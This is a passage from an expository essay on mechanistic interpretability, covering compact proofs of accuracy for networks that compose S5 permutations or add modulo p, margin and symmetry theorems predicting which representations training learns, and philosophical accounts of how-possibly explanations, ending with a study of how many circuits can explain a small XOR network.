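Wu and colleagues also built a verifier from the coset account, but the accuracy it guaranteed was 0% for every network. The idealized coset networks had a positive margin, but the possible error was always larger than the margin. The coset account does not cover a bias, but training networks without one did not help. They describe no separate verifier for the matrix account, which treats the ReLU step as a black box and so provides little information for a proof.

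Many of the networks with poor guarantees did not fit the ρ-set description. In some, the vector q differed from neuron to neuron. These networks also had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a worse solution. In others, some pairs of vectors were missing. Of the 100 networks, 45 had one of these faults. (These are not the 45 networks with a guarantee of at least 95%.) The other 55 had an average guarantee of 91.7%, which accounts for nearly all of the average of 50.4% across all 100.

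These faulty networks are also accurate, so they must solve the task in some way that the catalog does not yet fully describe. Their share was 48% for the group S4 and 78% for A5, the even permutations of five objects.

### What a high guarantee is evidence for

Anyone can find a network's accuracy on S5 by running all 14,400 pairs, so the guarantee itself is not new information. The guarantee is interesting because the explanation was good enough to produce it with little computation. *Math for AI safety* (2026) distinguishes the theorem that an algorithm based on representations is correct from the empirical finding that trained networks contain it. A compact proof connects the two by measuring how far a particular network departs from the algorithm.

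This is stronger evidence than a good fit to the logits, which both earlier accounts also had. The verifier's error limit is small only if the real hidden layer and output weights are close to the idealized ones, so a network that reached the same logits with a very different hidden layer would normally not get a small limit.

But a high guarantee does not exclude every rival explanation. One could describe the same 25 neurons without mentioning representations, by saying that each one excludes the answers that put a certain object in a certain place. With the heights and output weights filled in, this version of the coset account would lead to the same idealized network and the same guarantee. The proof therefore shows that the ρ-set description is sufficient for the guarantee, but not that it is the only one that is.

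The theorem being proved is also only about behaviour. *Same behavior, different mechanism* constructs a network with loops and a chain without loops whose outputs follow the same probabilities. No number of input-output tests can distinguish them, but recording a single internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Any accuracy guarantee that holds for one also holds for the other, so the evidence about mechanism has to come from the steps of the proof.

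*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations by both accuracy and simplicity. This works well if one explanation gives a better guarantee with a proof of the same length. It does not settle how to rank a long proof with a tight guarantee against a short proof with a loose one, such as those in the second and third rows of the table above.

### Why a guarantee can fail

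The simplest reason for a poor guarantee is a wrong or incomplete explanation, as in the 45 faulty networks. But ten of the networks in which Wu and colleagues found no fault also had guarantees below 95%. The other figures imply that the guarantees for these ten averaged between 54% and 77%.

Noise in the network may also weaken the guarantee. A trained network's weights never match a formula exactly, and a proof has to cover the case where the small deviations combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of several matrices separately, the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice.

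A clumsy proof can also lower the guarantee. In the last two rows of the table, leaving out one algebraic trick halved the guarantee for the same networks. Wu and colleagues concede that their coset verifier may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions, since nobody has a fixed method for turning an informal explanation into a proof. The coset account's 0% is therefore weak evidence against it. By contrast, they think that deleting or changing parts of a network can refute an explanation but gives weaker support when the explanation passes.

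### Adding numbers by measuring an area

The Pizza algorithm shows how far the provable error bound can be from the true error. *Modular addition without black-boxes*, by Chun Hei Yip and three co-authors, again including Gross, explains how the ReLU layer doubles the midpoint's angle in a network that has constant attention and adds modulo 59.

Nearly every neuron works at one main frequency and has its own phase φ, which determines where its wave peaks. The phase of its output weights is almost exactly 2φ, and the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. With w = 2πk/59 as before, the sum over very many such neurons would approach the integral

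∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

taken over a full turn of φ. This is the wave that the Pizza needs, before multiplication by the midpoint's distance from the centre. A real network has only finitely many neurons, so it approximates the area under the curve with rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, whose width depends on the size of the neuron's weights.

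Because the curve's slope never exceeds 2, the researchers could prove an upper bound on the error of this approximation using only the neurons' phases and weights. For the four frequencies of their main network, the proven bounds were between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, while the true errors were only 3% to 5%. Errors from overlapping rectangles partly cancel errors from gaps between them, but the researchers knew of no way to prove how much without much computation. These figures describe the ReLU layer's approximation and do not guarantee a percentage of correct answers.

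They trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them each neuron's input and output had the same main frequency. These 100 networks used 358 frequencies, and the true errors were below 10% for 82% of those frequencies. The proven limit on the error for this group had a median of 40%, compared with 85% for a calculation that ignores the explanation. Wu and colleagues speculate that their networks with missing pairs may use a similar approximation.

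The same analysis resolved conflicting evidence about the main network's type. Its architecture suggests a Pizza, but the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in its logits and the Pizza formula only 86%. Yip and colleagues traced this to weak waves at twice each neuron's main frequency. These waves help the right answer most when a and b are nearly opposite, which is where the Pizza is weakest. When they took only the absolute-value half of the ReLU, which carries out the doubling, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the Clock formula 85%. Fitting formulas only to the complete logits would therefore have misclassified the network as a Clock.

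### Towards larger networks

So far, researchers have had to write each compact proof by hand for a particular kind of network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this for language models by using a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites the activity of several layers as a combination of simpler features. The proof treats the features separately, so it loses accuracy wherever they interact. In experiments on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the researchers obtained meaningful limits within single layers but none for the whole model. They also trained crosscoders with much weaker interactions, which should reduce the error.

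Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove a limit on how far such an auxiliary network can depart from the layer it stands for when someone rewords the input. For the language model GPT-2, the gap grew in the later layers. Special training reduced the provable gap in one middle layer by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 after a rewording. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases when they replaced a single word with a synonym.

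## Working out the candidates before training

Researchers found most of the algorithms described so far by reverse-engineering trained networks. A few have instead started from the task and derived which solutions a network could use or would tend to learn.

### Weights written by hand

The simplest result of this kind is a set of weights that someone writes down without any training. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, did this for a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their preactivation instead of applying a ReLU. With w = 2πk/p as before, a neuron of frequency k has the preactivation

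cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are random phases, and its weight to the logit of c is cos(wc + φ + ψ). Squaring the preactivation produces the product of the two waves, and this product contains the wave cos(w(a + b) + φ + ψ). Multiplying that wave by the output weight gives ½cos(w(a + b − c)) plus a term that still contains the phases.

The first part no longer depends on φ or ψ, so it is the same for every neuron with that frequency, and the contributions add up. The other terms keep a random phase and largely cancel in a wide network. Summing over all frequencies produces a spike in the logits at the right answer.

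This proves that such a network can express a solution made of waves. The solution is approximate and improves with width. For ReLU neurons, Gromov had only numerical evidence that the same weights work. The networks he trained came close to his formula and reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than his weights did, because training could tune the phases while his were random. His networks also learned to multiply modulo p, for which he had no formula, so training can find solutions before anyone has written them down.

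### The largest margin

Gromov's weights do not explain why training produces waves rather than another solution that fits the data. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, show that the same type of network can also store a lookup table for any rule, using two neurons for each input pair. One neuron squares the sum of two signals, the other squares their difference, and the network subtracts the second result from the first. This gives (1 + 1)² − (1 − 1)² = 4 for the stored pair and 0 for every other pair.

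They explain the preference by the margin, which is the smallest amount, across all input pairs, by which the right answer's logit exceeds the highest logit of any wrong answer. The margin is measured at a fixed overall size of the weights, because doubling every weight in this network would multiply all the logits by eight. Wei and co-authors had earlier proved that if training penalizes large weights and the penalty shrinks towards zero, the margin of the network with the lowest possible loss approaches the largest possible margin.

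Morwani and colleagues proved that, for a prime p and at least 4(p − 1) neurons, each neuron in any network with the largest margin uses a single frequency, with phases that obey Gromov's relation. They also proved that every frequency appears in at least one neuron of such a network.

The first property follows from the size limit. A neuron's average contribution to the lead is a sum over frequencies, and each term is the product of three wave heights, one for each input and one for the output. Because the limit applies to the squares of these heights, a neuron that splits its allowance evenly between two frequencies contributes only about 71% of what it could with one. The second property holds because the best network gives all wrong answers the same logit. Its logits therefore form a perfect spike at the right answer, which requires every frequency. For p = 71, the paper's formula gives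 the waves about six times the margin of the lookup table, even with the table's weights scaled as favourably as possible.

The same argument works for S5. Each neuron uses one irreducible representation, and all six nontrivial representations appear. (For some other groups, the largest margin needs only some of them.)

These theorems assume a good deal:

- The neurons square their input. In the researchers' own ReLU networks, each neuron's strongest frequency typically held about 90% of its power, so the prediction was nearly right but not exact.
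- The training data contain every input pair. The theorems therefore concern which solution wins and have no bearing on how a network gets withheld pairs right.
- The size of the weights is a sum of cubes over neurons, while ordinary weight decay uses squares.
- Training finds the network with the lowest possible loss. The researchers checked in experiments that their networks came close, but they did not prove it.

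The networks in the earlier catalogs mostly fall outside these conditions. Nanda and colleagues' transformer used five of 56 frequencies, but the theorem would require all of them. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding use about n/2 frequencies. These networks are much closer to the theorem's setting and to its prediction. For S5, the theorem requires at least 1,190 neurons, but Chughtai and colleagues' networks had 128, and most used two representations.

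*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the last assumption by analyzing the training itself. It also uses squaring neurons and the complete table, and it replaces the real loss with an approximation that holds while the logits are small. Under these conditions, it proves that almost every random start leads each neuron to a single irreducible representation and its complex conjugate. For groups in which the order doesn't matter, such as addition, a given neuron is equally likely to end up with any nontrivial representation, and the one that starts out dominant suppresses the rest.

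For other groups, their theorem also determines how the weights of one neuron are related, in the same form that Wu and colleagues had found in trained ReLU networks. But the theorem does not require the neuron's vectors u and v to come from a finite ρ-set, so the values need not be constant on cosets, and each neuron may have its own q.

### Symmetry as a limit

A third approach starts from the symmetry of the task. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, use the term for rules such as a + b = b + a and (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). They trained networks 20 times per task and measured how far the predictions violated these rules. Runs below a certain level of violation had perfect test accuracy. Adding a penalty for violations made networks generalize up to about 100 times sooner.

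Part of this result is unsurprising. If a network has learned 3 + 5 and the penalty makes it give the same answer for 5 + 3, it has in effect received the label of a withheld pair. The proof that modular addition leads to a closed curve also assumes that the embedding already lies in a continuous one-dimensional group, which nearly implies a circle.

*Grokking as a Subspace Search*, a preprint by Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), makes a more exact prediction. The researchers used Stander and colleagues' setup, with a one-layer ReLU network trained on 40% of the S5 table. Each coordinate of the embedding has one value for each of the 120 permutations, so those values form a point in a 120-dimensional space. They asked which part of this space a network should end up using.

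The table has a symmetry on both sides. If we multiply every left input by a fixed permutation g on the left, and every right input by a fixed h on the right, the answer changes from ab to g(ab)h. This relabels the permutations but leaves the task unchanged. Jeong and colleagues require that a suitable subspace respect both kinds of relabelling. By their theorem, the only such subspaces are those built from complete irreducible representations, where a representation with d rows contributes d² dimensions. They only sketch the proof in the preprint, but the argument is standard algebra, as they acknowledge.

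The theorem reduces the candidates from the infinitely many subspaces of a 120-dimensional space to 2⁷ = 128, one for each subset of the seven irreducible representations, counting the empty one. The researchers then require the chosen representations to be faithful, meaning that together they distinguish every other permutation from the identity. The sign representation fails on its own because it assigns 1 to all 60 even permutations.

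But faithfulness excludes very little. Each of the five larger representations of S5 is faithful on its own, so 124 of the 128 subspaces pass, including the whole 120-dimensional space. Choosing the smallest of these leaves two candidates, the 16-dimensional subspaces of the two representations whose matrices have four rows. The theorem does not show that training favors the smallest subspace, so evidence for that has to come from experiments.

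### Giving the subspace and taking it away

In 20 runs without interference, the networks had memorized the training pairs by step 390. They took a median of 64,050 steps to reach 95% accuracy on the withheld pairs, with individual seeds taking between 27,600 and 160,500. When Jeong and colleagues repeated the training but projected the embeddings onto one of the 16-dimensional candidates after every step, the median fell to 150 steps.

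Networks still generalized after 240 to 270 steps when their embeddings were projected onto the subspace only once, at the start. Networks confined to a random subspace of the same size never fitted even the training pairs, and networks did worse the more of a representation their subspace left out. The delay before generalization also shrank sharply on eleven other groups and in transformers with up to twelve layers. This is good evidence that the subspace is useful. But the researchers had given the network information computed from the full multiplication table, so the speed-up does not show whether a network would end up in that subspace without that information.

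For a finer test, they rotated the starting embeddings so that a chosen share α of their squared size lay in the subspace. A random start has a share of about 16/120, or 0.133. Before seeing the data they had listed five possible formulas for the generalization step, and the best was

t₀ + C/αᵖ,

where t₀, C and p are constants to fit (p here is an exponent and has nothing to do with the modulus). Fitted only to the rotated runs, it predicted 63,158 steps for the untouched ones, which is 1.4% below the observed median. The other four formulas missed by at least 29%.

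The agreement is impressive but probably a little lucky, because the seeds vary widely. The researchers had also compared the five formulas on data that included the untouched runs. On a second set of seeds, the exponent was 4.4, not 3.2, so the shape of the curve is better established than its constants.

The opposite experiment left out every faithful representation. A network with only the sign and trivial representations can distinguish inputs only as even or odd. From that it can compute whether the product is even or odd, but 60 permutations share each parity, so its accuracy over the whole table is at most 1/60. With only the trivial representation, the maximum is 1/120.

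For the pairs held out in their S5 experiments, the researchers calculated 149 and 75 correct answers out of 8,640. All ten seeds gave exactly these numbers. Across 163 combinations of group, task and withheld representations, accuracy levelled off within 3% of the predicted ceiling on average.

These numbers confirm the calculation more than the theory of grokking, because no network can recover information that its embeddings have discarded, whatever it would do without that constraint. Jeong and colleagues concede this and use the timing results to support their claim that the delay is a search. The ceiling also applies only to the unfaithful subspaces, so it doesn't explain why a network would use 16 dimensions rather than 25 or 36.

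### Where the untouched networks went

Without intervention, the final embeddings had a median share of 0.905 in the predicted subspace. For most of the delay, the networks' progress on the group structure was mainly in the sign representation, which cannot solve the task. The faithful representation overtook it only near the end. Rotating the embeddings towards the subspace at step 5,000 shortened the delay in all five runs tested, by a median factor of 2.2.

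But eight of the 20 networks stopped at a share between 0.33 and 0.58 and still generalized fully. The rest of their embedding's squared size may have been unused, or these networks may have relied partly on other representations, as some of Chughtai and colleagues' networks did.

The same one of the two tied candidates won all 20 runs, and the researchers do not know why. They identify it as the representation behind the coset circuit that earlier work had found. If that is the standard representation, it may have won because its ρ-set circuit is smaller. But the other candidate won all ten runs in which the researchers gave it a starting share of 0.18.

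In September 2026, *Math for AI safety* still described the choice of representations as something researchers "discover after the fact". The new preprint shortens the list of candidates for S5 before training, but it relied on trained networks to determine which of the two candidates they learn. Nobody appears to have replicated its experiments yet. A related paper, *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026), uses exact representations of S5 and other groups to study transformers during training, but it is not a replication.

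### One subspace, several algorithms

Even a correct prediction of the subspace would not settle the dispute between the matrix and coset accounts, because both algorithms need the same subspace. The 25 cosets, one for each pairing of an object with a place, can be written as lists of 120 zeros and ones. These lists span only the 16 dimensions of the standard representation and one more for a constant. In Jeong and colleagues' experiments, a subspace built from the full set of cosets was as fast as the one built from the representation.

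For modular addition, Morwani and colleagues likewise point out that different algorithms can use the same waves. Their theorem does rule out a Pizza in their own architecture, because the largest margin requires the same lead for every input pair, and a Pizza's lead shrinks as the two inputs approach opposite points on the circle. But their network has separate weights for a and b. The theorem doesn't apply to Zhong and colleagues' Model A, which uses one embedding for both inputs and adds them before the hidden layer, so a Pizza can use the same waves there.

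Studying trained networks shows that a solution is possible. A derivation can show that the solution had to be one of these candidates, which comes closer to what Dray called explaining why-necessarily. But this conclusion holds only if several premises do. The task must have an exact symmetry that researchers can write down and that is explicit in the network's inputs. Jeong and colleagues report that behind an ordinary encoder, which first turns raw data into features, their subspace is no better than a random one. Training must also arrive at a solution that respects the symmetry, even though the training data, a random 40% of the table, does not. Finally, training must favour the smallest subspace or the largest margin, which nobody has proved for the ReLU networks in the S5 experiments.

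## What a list of possible mechanisms explains

Without such a proof, the catalogs for modular addition and S5 remain possibly incomplete lists of mechanisms that networks could use. Philosophers of science disagree about what a description of a possible mechanism explains. Some regard it as an explanation that still lacks evidence. Others think that showing how something is possible is a separate achievement with its own standards.

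### Equations for a nerve impulse

Craver defends the stricter view with a case from neuroscience. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the action potential, the brief electrical pulse of a nerve cell. During the pulse, the cell's membrane lets sodium and potassium ions through, and the voltage across it rises from between −60 and −70 millivolts to about +35, then falls again. The term for the sodium current contains the factor m³h, where m and h vary with voltage and time.

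The factor m³h suggests a mechanism in which sodium can pass only if three particles in the membrane have all moved to an open position, each with probability m, and no other particle is blocking the way, which has probability h. If the particles move independently, the probability that sodium can pass is m³h. Hodgkin and Huxley had roughly this picture in mind, but they insisted that the success of their equations was no evidence for it. They thought that equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the membrane's behaviour equally well. Craver also quotes Michael Mauk's remark that even lookup tables could have replaced this part of the model.

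Craver considers the particles at most a how-possibly sketch. Bertil Hille and his colleagues later proposed a set of possible mechanisms and excluded some of them on experimental and theoretical grounds. Nobody could explain the action potential until biochemists isolated the membrane proteins that change shape to let the ions through. On this view, a list of possible mechanisms helps researchers search for an explanation but is not itself an explanation.

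The research on S5 fits this pattern quite well. Chughtai and colleagues proposed one mechanism, Stander and colleagues proposed a rival, and Wu and colleagues used the strengths and gaps of both to describe a third that closely fits many of the networks. An exact counterpart to Mauk's remark is a table of the 3,481 sums modulo 59, which predicts every answer of a perfect network but doesn't show how the network works.

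Craver distinguishes whether a description is true of a system from how complete it is. A mechanism sketch has gaps, which researchers sometimes cover with words like "encode" or "represent" that stand in for an unknown process. Nanda and colleagues' account of their main network was a sketch because it did not explain how the ReLU layer produces the products for three of the five frequencies. The Clock formula describes Model B without such gaps, but if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, it is false of that network's first layer. Adding detail to a catalog entry therefore does not make it true of any particular network.

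Craver's standard applies to one description of one system at a time, so it does not settle what the whole list is good for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists taxonomies among the things that are not mechanisms, and gives the example of the periodic table, which describes no mechanism but contains information about how countless mechanisms work. Chughtai and colleagues hoped for a "periodic table" of circuits, and a catalog of algorithms resembles the periodic table in this respect too.

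### Showing that and explaining how

In *Three conceptions of explaining how possibly*, Persson (2009) objects to the habit of reducing how-possibly explanations to some other kind of explanation. He distinguishes three varieties, and the network catalogs contain examples of each.

Some how-possibly explanations show that an event does not conflict with what people believed beforehand, as Dray's ladder did. The Pizza does this for someone who knows that the addition formulas need products and that constant attention cannot supply them, and then learns that Model A adds correctly. Others offer a potential explanation and leave its truth open, which helps to map the conceptual possibilities. The table with one neuron for each pair of inputs is an example, since nobody claims that a network that generalizes works that way. Still others are partial explanations, which are meant to establish that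 a certain mechanism could produce the result and did, without giving all the details. Chughtai and colleagues intended their account of S5 as a partial explanation. They claimed that their networks multiply matrices but could not work out how the ReLUs do it for the larger ones.

The same entry can belong to more than one of these varieties, and the evidence that counts against it depends on which one is meant. Model B's disc-shaped first layer is a serious problem for the Clock as a partial account of Model B, but not as a potential explanation of how some network could add, because the trigonometry is correct and attention can multiply. Much of the argument over whether the Clock "exists" is easier to follow when it is clear which of these claims is being disputed.

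Brainard (2020), in *How to Explain How-Possibly*, distinguishes demonstrating that something is possible from explaining how it is possible, which is the greater achievement. This distinction matters for deciding what belongs in a catalog. The row for "non-circular" solutions in Zhong and colleagues' table demonstrates that such solutions are possible but does not yet explain how. By contrast, Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the Pizza algorithm doubles the angle, and Yip and colleagues later explained how it does so.

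Brainard also requires a how-possibly explanation to relieve an "imaginative frustration", so that people can imagine how the thing could come about as well as know that it is possible. Whether an explanation does this depends on the audience, as Hempel had complained about Dray's examples. A mathematician who works with representations every day may find the matrix account of S5 easy to imagine, while someone else finds the cosets easier. The requirement helps describe what people gain from an explanation, but it cannot decide between two entries. Her account doesn't need it to, because a how-possibly explanation must also be a potential explanation of why the thing actually happens.

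### Formal models and a rubber tube

In 2010, Patrick Forber tried to describe how-possibly explanations that are complete as they stand, using cases from evolutionary biology. As Pearson recounts, Forber separates local explanations, which concern concrete particulars such as a population with its actual size, from global ones. A global explanation replaces the population with a variable and shows only that an outcome is consistent with certain assumptions. Forber considers the global kind complete because it does everything it is meant to do. Thomas Reydon objected in 2012 that purely formal models have no empirical content, so they have nothing in particular to explain.

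Gromov's weights for modular addition are global in this sense, since his formula leaves the modulus open. An account of how Model A could add 0 and 26 with its three main frequencies is local. But Reydon's objection has less force for networks than for populations. A formal model of a population never becomes a population, whereas loading Gromov's weights into a computer, with the modulus set to 59 and a wide enough layer, produces a network that adds, and the formula explains why it does.

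Anyone can build a network that runs on Gromov's rule, but possible mechanisms usually can't be checked this way. *Is credibility a guide to possibility?* uses the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation as an example. Individuals on a grid move to another square if fewer than a third of their neighbours are of their own type. Although they are content to live in mixed areas, they soon separate into clusters. Real cities differ so much from the grid that it is hard to justify conclusions about any of them, so philosophers have suggested that the model describes only a possible mechanism of segregation. Even this modest claim is hard to check, because nobody can build a city that runs on Schelling's rule.

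Pearson thinks Forber's account is too narrow because it leaves out possible mechanisms that are not formal models. Pearson's example is Wilhelm His, a nineteenth-century embryologist who imitated the growth of embryos with leather straps and rubber tubes. When he slit a rubber tube along part of its length and bent it, the slit gaped like the tube that develops into the brain and spinal cord. He could imitate the frontmost fold of the brain by pulling back the open end with a thread.

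These models are useless as a partial list of the causes of development, because the force came from His's hands. Pearson argues that they served a different purpose. His's rival Ernst Haeckel held that embryos pass through the forms of their evolutionary ancestors, and he wrote that mechanical principles were of no value for explaining them. The rubber tube showed that pushing and pulling can produce such shapes. Pearson calls this general kind of approach an explanatory strategy. If the audience doubts that a strategy could work at all, a how-possibly explanation fully succeeds when it removes that doubt, even though it identifies no actual cause.

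Gromov chose his network's weights himself, much as His shaped the tube by hand, so his construction doesn't show what training does. But it does show that a network with one hidden layer can add by combining waves.

Pearson also argues that a strategy can explain an actual outcome if the available alternatives would not have led to it. This applies to the third network, which nobody has examined, if it answers withheld pairs correctly. Memorization would not have led to those answers, so the network's success depends on some computation that extends to new pairs. This is a true explanation of an actual network, and it doesn't require attributing a particular algorithm to the network. But it explains little, because it only excludes memorization.

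### What the word "possible" covers

Verreault-Julien (2018), in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, treats a how-possibly explanation as a claim that something is a possible explanation. Models are evidence for such claims. He restates the idea in a simple notation in *Three Strategies for Salvaging Epistemic Value in Deep Neural Network Modeling* (2023). An actual explanation has the form "p because q", where p describes what one wants to explain and q does the explaining. A how-possibly explanation has the form

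◇(p because q),

where ◇ means "it is possible that". Such a claim is true or false, but one can assess it only after specifying the kind of possibility, such as mathematical or causal.

For the third network, let p be "it adds modulo 59 correctly" and let q be "it finds the midpoint of two points on a circle and doubles the angle". The four grades of possibility used here are four readings of ◇, and each requires different evidence. Trigonometry is enough to show that the procedure is correct on paper, but showing that training can produce it requires trained networks or a theorem about training.

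People also use "possible" to mean that nothing they know rules the explanation out. On this reading, as Verreault-Julien points out, ignorance produces possible explanations. In early 2021, some people developed unusual blood clots after receiving AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. One haematologist said that the cause could be the vector, an additive or something in the production process, and later studies pointed to the vector. A layperson could have ruled out even less and would have had a longer list of possible causes, but it would be strange if that made the list more valuable. In *How-possibly explanations in economics*, Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien call it an open question how to assess the value of such explanations.

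A catalog of algorithms avoids this problem if its entries rest on constructions, proofs or analyses of trained networks. Suppose researchers examine the third network and find that it doesn't use the Pizza algorithm. Given what they now know, the Pizza is no longer a possible explanation of that network. But a network can still add that way, so the algorithm stays in the catalog.

The notation also separates the parts of an explanation from the "because" that connects them. In *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain* (2023), Verreault-Julien argues that a model can accurately represent both the thing to be explained and the thing that is supposed to explain it, and still give only a possible explanation. For example, Chughtai and colleagues' main network composes permutations correctly, and its hidden layer contains the product matrix, but the coset account put in doubt whether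 the matrix is why the network composes them correctly.

Verreault-Julien discusses neural networks as tools for explaining something else. In one of his cases, Fennell and colleagues trained a network on how quickly people spotted coloured targets, then used it to predict the results for all 16,777,216 colours of a standard computer palette. The predictions support a possible explanation of why tigers are orange: most mammals other than humans can't distinguish red from green, so orange looks green to them and hides a tiger from its prey almost as well as green would. Verreault-Julien thinks such an explanation can have value even if the network is partly opaque, for instance if researchers know its algorithm in outline. In the catalogs, researchers are trying to explain the network itself, so they can't rely on background knowledge of which algorithm it carries out, because that is what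 they want to find out.

### Twenty million versions of a small circuit

Neuroscientists have studied how many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour on a much larger scale. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder reported simulations of some 20 million versions of a small circuit that produces a rhythm in the stomachs of crustaceans. They varied the properties of the neurons and the strengths of the connections between them. Very different combinations turned out to produce nearly identical activity. (The 20 million are the versions they tried, not the versions that worked.)

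Prinz and her colleagues took this to suggest that individual animals could differ a great deal in these properties and still have working circuits. The simulations undermined the common assumption that a circuit needs specific values to function, and they did so without measurements from any particular animal. But the simulations could not show which combination a given lobster has, so a biologist who wants to predict how that lobster's rhythm will respond to a drug still has to examine it.

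The comparison with neural networks is limited because all the simulated circuits had the same few parts and differed only in their settings. They are more like two networks that add with the same algorithm but different frequencies than like a network that combines waves and one that looks answers up in a table. A catalog of algorithms needs stronger evidence because it involves a stronger claim, that the steps of the computation can differ as well as the numbers in it.

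### What a catalog explains without attribution

A catalog can explain that correct answers do not reveal the mechanism behind them because the same task and architecture can allow more than one. The most secure evidence comes from Morwani and colleagues, who showed that one type of network can add modulo p with waves or with a lookup table. Calculation shows that the weights for each method give the right answers, so the result does not depend on how anyone interprets a trained network.

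This doesn't yet show that training leaves the choice of mechanism open, because nobody has found the lookup table in a network that generalizes. Chughtai and colleagues' S5 experiment is better evidence, because the networks trained from its 50 seeds relied on different sets of representations. Stander and colleagues and Wu and colleagues also found that the weights concentrate on particular representations. So the runs differ in more than the order of their neurons, whichever account of the hidden layer is right.

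A catalog also helps explain how networks trained from different random starts can give the same answers while using different algorithms. Training penalizes only output errors and the size of the weights. If several mechanisms give the right answers with weights of acceptable size, different runs can settle on different ones. The catalog supplies the premise that several such mechanisms exist.

A list of possible mechanisms does not describe the history of any training run. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes constitutive explanations, which describe the inner workings of a system, from etiological ones, which describe the causes that led to it. Knowing that both outcomes are possible is a start, but to explain why one seed led to the standard representation and another to a five-row one, researchers would also have to follow the two runs through training.

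A catalog can also explain through what its entries share. *Models and Explanation* (Bokulich 2017) describes a proposal by Collin Rice, building on work by Robert Batterman, that a model should provide information about both what a phenomenon depends on and which changes would make no difference to it. When very different systems show the same pattern, an important part of the explanation is that their particular details are irrelevant. A description of a single network cannot show which details are irrelevant. For example, someone who had studied only Nanda and colleagues' main network could not tell whether its particular frequencies matter. Networks trained from other seeds used other frequencies and gave equally correct answers. The analyzed networks all combine several waves to separate the right answer from the wrong ones.

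How much such a shared feature explains depends on the question. Bokulich (2014), in *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes*, makes this point about vegetation that grows in regular bands, which scientists can reproduce in highly simplified simulations. She argues that philosophers who separate how-possibly from how-actually explanations have paid too little attention to how abstractly one describes the phenomenon. McCracken and colleagues' argument about waves explains why Model A needs only a few circles, and it applies equally to Model B, regardless of which of them is a Pizza. But to explain why Model A, with only one circle left, fails for particular differences between its inputs, one needs the Pizza's formula and evidence that Model A follows it. The same catalog can thus contain an actual explanation of an abstract fact and only possible explanations of a more specific one. Even the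 abstract explanation requires evidence that the network uses waves.

Researchers do not have that evidence for the third network. Suppose the network gives a wrong answer to 0 + 26 after someone deletes all but one of its circles. If it is a Pizza and the remaining circle has frequency 17, the two inputs lie almost opposite each other and the error is easy to understand. If it is a Clock, the error must have some other cause. The catalog contains both conditional statements, but not the information needed to turn either into an explanation of this error.

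### Gaps in the list

In about two thirds of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer runs, the embeddings failed the test for circles, and nobody has identified the algorithms in those runs. One might object that a list this incomplete explains nothing. The entries may be the mechanisms that researchers find easiest to recognize, and whatever they have in common could be an effect of that selection. Further analysis might add entries that look nothing like the existing ones.

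The objection applies to some conclusions people draw from catalogs. Anyone who claims that all networks add with waves must know what the unexplained runs do or have a derivation that covers them. Estimating how common each mechanism is also requires a representative sample of networks. Even Chughtai and colleagues' supposedly complete list for S5 was complete only under the matrix account, which soon had a rival.

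But two sound entries are enough to show that a task can be done in more than one way, however many other ways the list leaves out.

A problem with the two entries themselves can threaten it. One of them may rest on a mistaken analysis, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue about the Clock in Model B. Or the two may be the same mechanism described differently, which is roughly what Wu and colleagues concluded about matrices and cosets. Researchers raised both objections within a few years by looking more closely at entries already on the list.

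The claim also has to be worth making. People doubted whether training the same kind of network repeatedly would lead to different mechanisms, because the universality hypothesis suggests that it would not. No programmer would be surprised that a task has several correct algorithms, or that a large enough network can store a table, so the two entries count against the hypothesis only if they come from trained networks. The evidence is most open to dispute on this point.

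## When one entry explains a particular network

To conclude that a trained network implements the algorithm in a catalog entry, researchers need evidence that favours that entry over other explanations of the network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability can provide such evidence. They used networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations and check each one, and in most of these networks many candidates passed the tests.

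### Listing every explanation

The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes exclusive or (XOR). It takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. An explanation of this network specifies the logic gates it combines, such as AND and OR, and the neurons that implement them.

The researchers searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they deleted neurons and connections in every possible way and kept each remaining part, or circuit, that still gave perfect answers by itself. This left 85 circuits. For each one, they looked for ways to label every neuron with a logic gate that matched its activity and followed from the labels in the layer before. They found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

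They also started from the algorithm. They wrote down a logical formula for XOR and looked for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. They tried two formulas and found 159 perfect matches, with each formula matching the network in more than one place.

As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from the network, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from the algorithm. These medians leave out networks with no valid explanation. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but using more than four gates did not reduce it further. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

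### Swapping values between two runs

Méloux and colleagues judge a match between a formula and a group of neurons by its causal alignment, which means that changing a step in the formula has the same effect as changing the corresponding neurons. Take the formula with the steps

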